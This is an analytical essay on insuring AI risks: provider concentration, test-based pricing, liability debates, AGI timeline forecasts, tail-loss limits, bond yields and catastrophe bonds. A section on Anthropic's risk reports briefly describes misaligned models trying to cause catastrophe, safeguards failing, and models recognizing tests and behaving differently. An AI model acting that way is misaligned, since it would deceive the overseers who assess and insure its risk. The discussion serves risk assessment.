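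### Three providers behind most business AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of business deployments of the large models on which companies build their own AI products. Elsewhere it describes the same figure as a share of the market for access to these models, so it may not match the share of policyholders who would suffer if one provider's models failed, particularly as many companies use several providers.

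Insurers worry that a fault in one provider's model could cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has sold 1,000 AI policies with a limit of $10 million each, and charges 2% of the limit, which brings in $200 million a year. If its customers choose providers as the market does, an average of about 270 depend on each of the three leading providers. If a fault in one of those providers' models led a tenth of its 270 customers to claim their full limit, the insurer would owe $270 million, more than the whole year's premiums.

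A fault in an AI model could be subtle. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable for everyone using that version at once, then withdrew the change about a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. A provider could also withdraw a model that thousands of companies relied on.

The concentration is less dangerous than it looks from market shares alone. Providers maintain several models with different weaknesses, most developers of AI products keep a rival's model ready as a backup, and providers often correct faults quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* concludes that insurers can manage the accumulation risk for now, through low limits and clauses that exclude failures of the underlying model. These measures leave the policyholder with the loss. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers a single provider's failure affecting many insurers'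 customers, and they regard this as the only new insurability problem on their map, because customers would not pay premiums high enough to cover it.

### Pricing without a claims record

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that underwriters test an AI system before they price it. The insurer would first calculate an expected loss by multiplying the cost of a failure, its probability per use and the amount of use. It would then adjust that figure for accumulation risk, the system's design and the customer's industry, and add a profit margin.

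Suppose an airline's customer service agent handles 2 million conversations a year. In tests on realistic conversations, it wrongly promises a refund in one conversation out of 5,000, which implies 400 such promises a year. At $250 each, the expected annual loss is $100,000. The insurer can make this estimate without any claims history and repeat the test whenever the airline changes its software. The estimate is accurate only if the agent behaves the same way in the tests as it does with real customers.

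Testing works much less well for catastrophes. If an agent completes 100,000 test conversations without a disaster, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. At 2 million conversations a year, that would allow up to about 60 disasters annually. To show that a disaster would happen less than once a century, the insurer would need about 600 million conversations without one. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence, as ten years without a loss is, because both are almost equally likely whether the tail risk is small or large.

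Red teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail, can help insurers estimate how large a claim might be. For example, it can show that an agent will leak a customer database under pressure. It does not show how often attackers would try this or succeed, which insurers also need to know to set a price.

Underwriters can also ask the company whether its AI agents act or only recommend, who supervises them, and what the company does after a near miss. An audit against a published standard would answer many of these questions, but standards vary widely in how much they require. The main international standard, ISO 42001, does not mention hallucinations, the false statements that AI models present as fact. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against them and outside testing every quarter.

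AIUC wrote the AIUC-1 standard and also sells insurance connected to it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has four authors from AIUC, including Cristian Trout, and others from insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report discloses the conflict of interest over AIUC-1, and readers can check its comparison of the standards against their published texts. Its optimism about the growth of AI insurance deserves more caution, since several of its authors' employers would profit from that growth.

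An insurer can make such safeguards a condition of cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends copying cyber insurers, who send applicants long questionnaires, require certain controls, and charge firms with good security less. But an annual questionnaire soon goes out of date, and companies often answer it wrongly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore suggests testing every few months and using the model provider's data to base premiums on actual use, as car insurers do when they track driving. The price could then change with the policyholder's exposure during the year.

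Insurers also need records to enforce exclusions. To refuse a claim because the fault lay in the underlying model, the insurer has to show that the customer's own software did not cause it. Claims staff might have to run the same instructions on the model without that software and compare the results. If the customer kept no logs, neither side would have much evidence.

### Will careful firms pay less?

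In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff cite the record of cyber insurance to question whether insurers will learn to charge careful AI companies less. To do so, an insurer must know which precautions prevent losses and whether a company has taken them. Cyber insurers struggled with both because the technology and the attackers kept changing and insurers had to rely heavily on what customers told them. AI changes at least as fast, and a developer knows far more about its own models than an underwriter does.

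Insurers sometimes have reasons not to learn from incidents. After a cyberattack, an insurer may appoint lawyers who stop the investigators from sharing their findings, even with the company that was attacked, so that nobody can use them to prove negligence. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that this happens, though he disagrees with them about much else. He thinks only disclosure rules and clearer liability law can prevent it.

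Trout replies to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that insurance can restrain AI companies even if insurers price each company's risk badly. Cyber insurers make a profit using crude measures such as a customer's size and industry. Premiums based on them still rise as a company does more, so a company that expands a risky activity pays more. He adds that insurers have begun to improve on these measures by scanning customers' systems continuously and requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication.

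Suppose two firms run equally large AI services. The careful one causes $1 million of expected losses a year and the careless one $3 million, but the insurer cannot tell them apart and charges each $2 million. Neither firm can lower its premium by being more careful. If either doubles the size of its service, its premium doubles to $4 million, so both have a reason to grow more slowly. Schwarcz and Wolff are therefore right about the incentive to take care, and Trout is right about the incentive to limit activity. But the careful firm pays twice its expected losses, and if it gives up its cover, the insurer has to charge the careless firm $3 million.

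Trout's argument also requires the total price to be about right, which a low limit prevents for the largest harms. Suppose a company has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $50 billion disaster and holds a policy with a $50 million limit. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer's share is $500,000. The company would pay the same premium for this risk if the disaster cost only $50 million. If the policy excludes catastrophes, the company pays no premium for them. Trout expects insurers to price catastrophic AI risk "all wrong" without intervention, and he proposes a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies.

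His best evidence that insurers could do better comes from nuclear power, where insurers estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years, which was correct to within a factor of ten. A government report at the time had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. Nuclear insurers had an easier task than AI underwriters because their engineers inspected a small number of reactors whose design changed slowly.

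Trout wrote the reply while working for AIUC, though he had finished the underlying research before he joined and AIUC did not pay for it.

### The developers' own insurance

The companies that build the most advanced models are hard to insure. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover because insurers are reluctant to take on lawsuits worth billions of dollars. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the true figure was much lower.

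A single case can cost more than that amount. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites, five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. OpenAI faces copyright claims from the New York Times and other publishers. Developers also promise to pay if a copyright owner sues certain business customers over a model's output, so they take back part of those customers' risk.

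In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California over his death, and other families have since sued over deaths they blame on chatbots. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that each of these cases could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Google faces a different kind of claim from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which says false statements in Google's AI search results cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

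These harms affect individual people and companies, and are far smaller than the catastrophes some AI researchers fear. Insurers can at least estimate their cost from earlier lawsuits over defamation, copyright and wrongful death. If developers already struggle to buy enough cover for these harms, insurers writing one-year contracts are unlikely to cover a loss a hundred times larger.

Trout expects the biggest companies to insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive can put money aside over many years, and it will not withdraw cover after a bad year. But the parent company's shareholders still bear every loss that the captive does not pass on to reinsurers, and the captive is not independent enough to challenge its parent's view of the risk. Smaller developers cannot easily set one up, so they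 would have to pay the market price or go without cover.

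## How fast AI tail risk grows and how large the losses could be

The earlier example of a hazard rate that grows 15% a year suits a danger that builds over decades, as climate risk does. Whether AI risk builds that slowly depends mostly on how soon AI systems become capable of causing a catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates of when that will happen differ by more than twenty years.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2050

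The slower view comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, run in April and May 2026. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a system on public sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical job, and costs at most five times as much as the person. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster chose 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their conditional chances gives a rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

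The faster view comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

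Differences in how the two groups define their milestones explain little of the gap. Beating the top experts is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional. The institute's conditions on price and the panel's agreement might delay its date by a few years, but hardly by twenty.

Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve in 2026. The institute also asked about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the hours a human expert would need. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon doubled every four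 months from that result, it would reach eight hours in less than six months.

The AI Futures Project had to revise its forecasts more abruptly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance.

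The November forecast depends heavily on that one estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 AI would contribute a factor of only about 1.2. The group published quickly, called part of its analysis highly preliminary, and wants a pause in AI development. Still, several of its simpler methods, which extend recent trends, also gave dates in 2027 or 2028.

An underwriter does not have to decide who is right, because even a small weight on the faster view can account for most of the price. Suppose the underwriter gives that view a 10% chance, and the hazard rate for an AI catastrophe in 2028 is 1% if it is right and 0.01% if it is wrong. The combined rate is about 0.11%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the view the underwriter thinks is probably wrong. These hazard rates are invented, and neither group forecast them. More capable AI makes a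 catastrophe possible, but its likelihood also depends on how the systems behave and who controls them.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The forecasts most naturally fit a sudden disaster, where a very capable AI system does something irreversible. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total.

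Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms from AI, such as fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs, gradually weaken the economic and political systems that help a society recover from shocks. A modest shock that those systems would once have absorbed then causes a collapse, and that shock need not involve AI. Kasirzadeh argues that this pathway deserves more attention, but she does not estimate its probability or say where the critical thresholds lie.

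A decisive catastrophe may produce no insurance claims until it happens, while an accumulating one produces many as it develops. But each premium covers only the policyholder's own loss. Suppose that AI-enabled fraud costs a group of banks $100 million a year and gradually destroys their customers' trust. Years later, an ordinary computer failure starts a bank run that costs $50 billion. The insurers who covered the fraud charged for the $100 million, and nobody charged the fraudsters' AI suppliers for making the bank run possible. The insurer who covered the computer failure probably based the price on earlier failures, when customers trusted their banks more.

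*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process. Governments and companies now serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, that need weakens, and so do people's ordinary ways of influencing institutions, such as voting and going on strike. Losing influence in one area also speeds its loss in others. A company that no longer needs many workers can use its wealth to lobby for laws that suit it. People could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power.

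No insurance contract would pay out if a population lost its influence over thirty years. A policy pays after an injury, property damage or a lawsuit on a particular date, and none of these would have happened. A thirty-year policy would have the same problem.

### A one-year term can be too short and too slow

The panel's median forecast is that AGI will arrive in 2050, so a company that buys a one-year policy in January 2027 would renew it 23 times before then. Its 2027 premium would include nothing for what its work contributes to the risk in 2050.

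If AI capabilities keep growing as they have recently, a one-year policy term is also too long. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, so actuarial models always describe outdated systems. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4–4.5 months. If the length doubles every four months, an agent that can handle three-hour tasks when a one-year policy starts can handle 24-hour tasks when it ends.

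Suppose, for simplicity, that the hazard rate grows in proportion to task length and that the insurer prices the policy using the hazard rate on its start date. The table shows what share of the expected loss the insurer collects in premiums.

| Length of policy | Hazard grows 15% a year | Hazard doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% | 30% |
| 4 months | 98% | 69% |
| 1 month | 99% | 92% |

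If the risk grows slowly, a yearly price is nearly right. If it grows quickly, the insurer collects less than a third of what it needs, even if its estimate on the first day was perfect. It could cover the gap by charging 3.4 times the opening rate, but it would then have to forecast how the hazard will grow, which Buffett said a seller of one-year policies did not need to do. Monthly policies would solve most of the insurer's problem, but the policyholder would risk a price rise or refusal every month.

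The length of tasks AI can complete may be a poor guide to the hazard, because METR measures it on software tasks and a system that can do longer tasks may also be better supervised. But the worst incidents seem to be getting more serious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds that agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, and contrasts an invented refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An insurer that priced a cyber policy in January would have been exposed to that change at the January price until renewal.

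The hazard can also fall during a policy year. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after AI systems misbehaved in a series of incidents. A customer who had paid for a year at the earlier rate would have overpaid.

### Low risk because of limited capabilities

Anthropic's own August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because Anthropic's models had limited capabilities and less because of their training or the safeguards around them. They called Anthropic's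 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for the low rating matters more to an insurer than the rating itself. The yearly hazard can be written as a product:

h = c × m × s

Here c is the chance that a system is capable of causing a catastrophe, m is the chance that a capable system would try to cause one during the year, and s is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose m is 5% and s is 20%. If c is 0.1%, the annual hazard, c × m × s, is 1 in 100,000. If new models raise c to 50%, the hazard becomes 1 in 200, even though m and s have not changed. This 500-fold increase could happen as quickly as a developer can train and release a model.

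Years without a catastrophe would not have helped an insurer anticipate this. While c is close to zero, no catastrophe occurs whether m and s are large or small. Smaller incidents can provide some information about m and s, as can tests of how a model behaves when it appears able to misbehave undetected. But a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on limited capabilities. It starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a related danger, that AI will speed up AI research until people lose control of it. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July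 2026 was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible, because a warning threshold should be reached before the danger is high, but they give an underwriter little reason to assume that next year's hazard will be like this year's.

In February, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low", but it raised that rating six months later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An insurer that wrote a one-year liability policy based on the February rating would have been halfway through it by then. Anthropic also disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. A one-year policy priced on the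 assumption that the filters covered everyone could have run for most of its term during that gap.

Insurers also know less than METR does. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An underwriter who read only the public version would have been too reassured. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk of losing control of AI even over a few months, but an insurer that sets a yearly premium assumes it can do so for twelve.

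### How much a limit leaves out

So far the example contracts have paid their full limit for a single event, which hides how the size of the loss affects the price. Consider AI disasters that cost at least $1 billion. Nobody has enough data to fit a distribution to them, so suppose that a loss ten times as large is one-tenth as likely. Statisticians call this a power law with exponent 1. If L is the loss in billions of dollars, the chance that it exceeds x is

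P(L > x) = 1/x

for any x from 1 to 100,000. The calculation counts anything larger as $100 trillion, which is roughly a year's output of the world economy. Without a cap the average loss would be infinite, as in one of Charpentier's fits to American hurricane losses.

A contract with a limit of M billion dollars pays the loss or the limit, whichever is smaller. Every loss in the example exceeds $1 billion, so the contract always pays at least that much. It pays each further dollar up to the limit only if the loss is large enough to reach it. The chance that the loss exceeds x billion dollars is 1/x, so these further payments average the area under 1/x from 1 to M, which is ln M billion dollars. The average total payment in billions is therefore 1 + ln M. Setting M to 100,000 gives the average loss, $12.5 billion.

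| Limit of the contract | Average payment per disaster | Share of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | 0.4% |
| $300 million | $300 million | 2% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 8% |
| $10 billion | $3.3 billion | 26% |
| $100 billion | $5.6 billion | 45% |
| $1 trillion | $7.9 billion | 63% |
| $100 trillion | $12.5 billion | 100% |

AIUC offers limits of up to $50 million, and the highest limit the Financial Times reported for OpenAI is $300 million. If a disaster that causes $12.5 billion in harm has a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, the expected harm is $12.5 million a year. Even an insurer that sells a $1 billion limit needs only $1 million of premium to cover its expected claims, and no premium covers the other $11.5 million. The insurer could estimate the yearly probability perfectly and still charge for only 8% of the expected harm.

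Each tenfold increase in the limit adds $2.3 billion to the average payment. Losses between $10 trillion and $100 trillion therefore add as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, although only 1 in 10,000 disasters would reach $10 trillion. An insurer could collect claims data for centuries without seeing a loss that large.

The exponent matters even more than the cap. With an exponent of 1.5, a loss ten times as large is about 32 times less likely. The average loss falls to $3 billion, and insurance with a $10 billion limit covers 79% of it. With an exponent of 0.7, a loss ten times as large is only five times less likely. The average rises to $103 billion, and the same insurance covers 4% of it. An underwriter could not tell from a few decades of ordinary AI claims which exponent applied to the largest losses.

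### Losses that nobody can pay

Raising the limit stops helping once a loss exceeds insurers' capital. In the example, 39% of the average loss comes from the part of each disaster above $800 billion, roughly the capital that American home, car and business insurers held in 2020. Insurers could not cover that part even if they spent all of their capital on one claim, and they could not spend it all because it also backs their other policies.

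Human extinction is the extreme case. Nobody would be left to make or pay a claim, so a contract promising $100 trillion in that event would cost the seller nothing and be worth nothing to the buyer. The expected claim would be zero whether the chance of extinction was one in a billion or one in ten, so the contract's price would carry no information about the risk.

Governments cannot fill this gap, although they often step in when private insurers cannot pay for a disaster. Trout (2024) points out in a footnote to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments are judgment-proof against existential risk too.

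Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that suggests it could have caused one too large to pay for. Liability premiums might then include part of the larger risk before anything irreversible happened. Trout objects that courts would have to guess how closely the two risks were related, that such warning accidents may be hard to find, and that developers might spend money on good lawyers instead of safety. Some American states also forbid insurance for punitive damages, so premiums there would not include them.

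Years without a disaster are even less informative about extinction risk than about other rare events. Insurers can learn from a flood because they survive it. Nobody would survive human extinction to study it, so any record people examine will show no extinction, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about whether survival should count as evidence at all.

Even if survival so far is evidence that extinction risk is low, it is weak evidence, like an insurer's ten years without a loss. An underwriter who initially thought yearly extinction chances of 0.1% and 1% equally likely would, after a decade of survival, favour the lower one by only about 52 to 48, even if the hazard had stayed constant.

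### What long-term interest rates can show

A thirty-year bond is a natural place to look for a price that takes the later years into account. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), argue that people who expected AI either to enrich them or to kill them would save less today. Someone who will soon be much richer has less need to save, and someone who expects to die cannot use the savings. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, because borrowers would have to offer more to attract lenders. In a simplified form,

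r = ρ + θg + h

r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth rate of consumption and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last term, h, is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%.

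Thirty-year bond yields can reflect extinction risk even though no contract pays after extinction, because people change how much they save while they are still alive. The yield also depends on expected risk over all thirty years. If investors expected no extinction risk for ten years and then 5% a year, the yield would rise by about 3.3 percentage points immediately.

Chow and his co-authors tested the part of the argument about growth with inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation expectations from many countries. They found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates, contrary to some recent research. There is less evidence on extinction, because no market has priced a large and rising risk of it. Long-term real rates were low when they first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, safe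 or dangerous, within thirty years.

Yields have risen since then. The thirty-year American inflation-linked yield was about 1.5% at the start of 2023 and about 2.5% in late 2025. But government deficits, central bank policy and AI companies' borrowing to build data centres also raise yields.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. The study covered few releases, and other news also moves bonds in the weeks after one, but rising fear of AI would have been expected to push yields up.

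The forecasts of 2026 imply much higher yields than these. If an investor gives even odds that growth jumps from 2% to 30% a year from 2028, which is one possible reading of the AI Futures Project's forecast, the ten-year real yield should be about 8.8% instead of 3%, with the same values for impatience and θ. The actual ten-year real yield never went much above 4% between 1997, when the American government first sold inflation-linked bonds, and 2025. On the expert panel's dates, a 40% chance of the same jump in 2050 would lift the thirty-year yield from 3% to about 4.2%. Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would make growth that fast, and if they are right, both yield estimates are too high.

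Investors may also be wrong, and the usual way of correcting a wrong price works badly here. Someone who thinks long-term yields are too low can bet against the bonds, but the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree before an extinction. Borrowing to spend now would be a better response, but most people cannot borrow much against future income. Higher saving could also push yields down. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may save more, and if AI makes the owners of capital richer, they tend to save much of the gain.

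Interest rates are also too blunt to replace a premium. A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction would be alarming, but it would add only 0.1 percentage points to bond yields, which can move that much in an ordinary week. The prospect of a $100 billion AI disaster would barely affect yields. If yields rose by several points, nobody could tell from that alone whether investors expected great wealth or extinction. Higher yields also raise interest costs for all borrowers alike, so a developer that doubled the risk would pay no more interest than a careful one.

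## Catastrophe bonds for AI risk

A catastrophe bond pays investors extra interest for bearing the risk of one defined disaster, whereas ordinary bond yields mix disaster risk with everything else that moves interest rates. Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes, and two proposals from 2026 would extend them to AI. The bonds bring in money from pension funds and hedge funds, which have far more capital than insurers, and usually run for about three years instead of one.

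### From the sponsor to the investor

Suppose a Florida insurer wants $100 million of protection against a severe hurricane for three years. As the sponsor of the bond, it sets up a special-purpose company, often in Bermuda, solely for this deal. The company sells $100 million of bonds to investors and keeps the money as collateral in safe assets such as short-term government debt. Each year the insurer pays the company a premium, which the company passes on to investors along with the interest on the collateral.

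The contract defines a trigger, the condition that a hurricane must meet for the bond to pay out. If no hurricane meets it, investors get their $100 million back after three years. If one does, the company gives some or all of the collateral to the insurer, and the investors lose that amount.

Bodoff (2009) gives the usual pricing formulas:

coupon = floating interest rate + spread

spread = expected loss × multiple

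An outside modelling firm usually calculates the expected loss as a yearly percentage of the collateral. If the expected loss is 2% and the multiple is 3, the spread is 6%, so the insurer pays $6 million a year on $100 million of collateral. Investors receive that $6 million plus whatever the collateral earns. Expected claims account for $2 million of the premium, and the other $4 million is a capital loading.

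The special-purpose company that issues a catastrophe bond holds every dollar it might have to pay, whereas a reinsurer can promise more than it holds because its customers rarely all claim in the same year. The insurer therefore needn't worry that the company will be unable to pay after a disaster, but investors must be paid for tying up, say, $100 million. They accept a modest premium above expected losses on hurricane bonds mainly because hurricanes seldom coincide with falls in their other investments.

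In the second quarter of 2026 the average spread was 6.63%, or 2.29 times the expected loss, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). Evans (2026) reported in *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* that the market had grown past $66 billion by mid-November.

These prices follow the supply of capital, much as reinsurance prices do. The average multiple in the second quarter of 2023 was 4.82. An insurer that sold a three-year bond with a 2% expected loss at that time would have paid a spread of about 9.6%, and about 4.6% for a replacement in 2026. In the first half of 2026, the average spread fell by almost one percentage point while the average expected loss rose by 0.3 points. AM Best attributed this to abundant capital and growing exposure, according to Risk & Insurance's *CAT Bond Issuance Hits Record High As Reinsurance Capital Floods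 Market* (2026).

### Three kinds of trigger

The trigger determines how quickly a bond pays and how closely the payment matches the sponsor's loss. The gap between payment and loss is called basis risk. The shares in the table are Artemis' figures for bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026.

| Trigger | The bond pays when | Speed | Basis risk | Share of issuance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own losses pass a threshold | Months or years, while the sponsor settles claims | Low | 81% |
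| Industry index | Estimated losses for the whole insurance industry pass a threshold | Usually months | Medium | 15% |
| Parametric | A measurement, such as wind speed, passes a threshold | Often weeks | High | 3% |

A bond with a parametric trigger can pay out quickly, but it can also pay nothing after a damaging event. In 2024 the World Bank arranged a $150 million bond for Jamaica whose trigger depended on a storm's position and central air pressure. That July Hurricane Beryl damaged thousands of homes, but its pressure was not low enough and the bond paid nothing. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa, a much stronger storm, met the conditions, and the World Bank confirmed a full payout within weeks. The bond covered less than 2% of Melissa's estimated $8.8 billion of damage. Jamaica bought $200 million of new cover in May 2026.

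Investors prefer payouts tied to a measured event because the insurer sponsoring the bond cannot influence it. Under an indemnity trigger, they depend on the insurer to choose its customers carefully and to resist inflated claims after a storm, even though it would be paying those claims with the investors' money.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are the nearest precedent for an AI bond, because a pandemic develops over months and its boundaries are harder to define than those of a hurricane, which is over in days and which meteorologists measure as it happens.

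After donors responded slowly to the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, the World Bank designed a scheme to send money to the poorest countries early in the next epidemic. In June 2017 it sold $320 million of bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts called swaps, all ending in July 2020. Japan and Germany paid the premiums. The safer bonds, worth $225 million, mainly covered pandemic influenza and paid a spread of 6.5%. The riskier bonds, worth $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases and paid 11.1%. In a severe coronavirus outbreak, holders of the riskier bonds could lose all their money, and holders of the safer bonds could lose a sixth.

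A coronavirus outbreak could trigger a payment only after twelve weeks had passed and the disease had killed at least 2,500 people, including at least 20 in a second country. Cases also had to still be growing in the developing countries that the World Bank serves.

The scheme's first test was an Ebola outbreak that killed nearly 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 to 2020. The bonds paid nothing because very few people died across the border in Uganda. A separate cash fund within the scheme sent roughly $60 million.

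China reported the first cases of what became COVID-19 on December 31, 2019. On April 17, 2020, the modelling firm responsible for checking the trigger confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition for a payout. By then, more than 130,000 people had died worldwide. The scheme paid 64 countries $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus and an average of about $3 million each. Bondholders lost $132.5 million, and the sellers of the swaps lost the rest.

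Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were "designed to fail". Money does the most good while an outbreak is still small enough to contain, but the bonds could pay only after the disease had killed thousands and crossed a border. The waiting period alone ruled out a payment before late March 2020.

The World Bank argued that the cash fund was for early help and the bonds were for severe pandemics. Strict conditions also kept the cover affordable, because a trigger that paid out for every worrying outbreak would have cost donors much more. The bonds were good value in the end, since their spreads cost about $75 million over three years and investors lost $132.5 million. Much of the criticism was about the type of cover the World Bank had chosen to buy.

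The three-year term caused a separate problem, because the cover expired in July 2020, in the middle of the pandemic, and the World Bank dropped its plan for a second issue. A buyer with a three-year contract faces fewer renewal dates than one with an annual policy, but can still lose cover when it is most needed.

### Cyber bonds

Cyber risk is closer to AI in subject. The London insurer Beazley arranged what it called the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, and it now has $670 million of them, according to Araullo's *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens*. Its latest, for $300 million, runs to the end of 2028 and pays if a single cyber event costs Beazley more than an agreed amount.

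The reinsurer Hannover Re took a different approach in 2024 with a one-year, $13.75 million bond. According to the Geneva Association, its payout depends on how long an outage lasts in the regions of a major American cloud provider. A similar bond could cover an outage at one of the three companies that supply most business AI. The length of an outage is easy to measure, but an AI model that keeps running and gives wrong answers would not trigger the bond.

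Investors at first charged a lot for the novelty of cyber catastrophe bonds. According to AM Best research reported in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*, Beazley's 2024 bonds had multiples between 10.5 and 11.3. The multiples on the latest bond range from 5.1 to 8.5, still well above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property bonds. AM Best thinks investors may now charge less for novelty, or that Beazley and its rival Chubb may have persuaded them by explaining their portfolios and models in detail. Property multiples also fell during 2025, so cheap capital probably accounts for part of the drop in cyber multiples.

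Cyber bonds totalled only $1.235 billion at the end of 2025, about 2% of all catastrophe bonds. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that they supply about 0.5% of cyber cover. They also started with advantages that an AI bond would lack. The insurer Beazley sells cyber policies to thousands of firms and has years of claims to show investors. An AI developer would be selling the risk of its own products, with no record of catastrophic losses.

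### A bond for five AI developers

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds without going through an insurer. Each developer would pay the coupon, and hedge funds and specialist catastrophe funds would put up the collateral, which would pay for the damage if a defined AI disaster occurred.

They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which they consider consistent with how investors have treated new and uncertain risks. From these they calculate a yearly coupon of 10% to 14%. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each paid about $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support $350–500 million of collateral.

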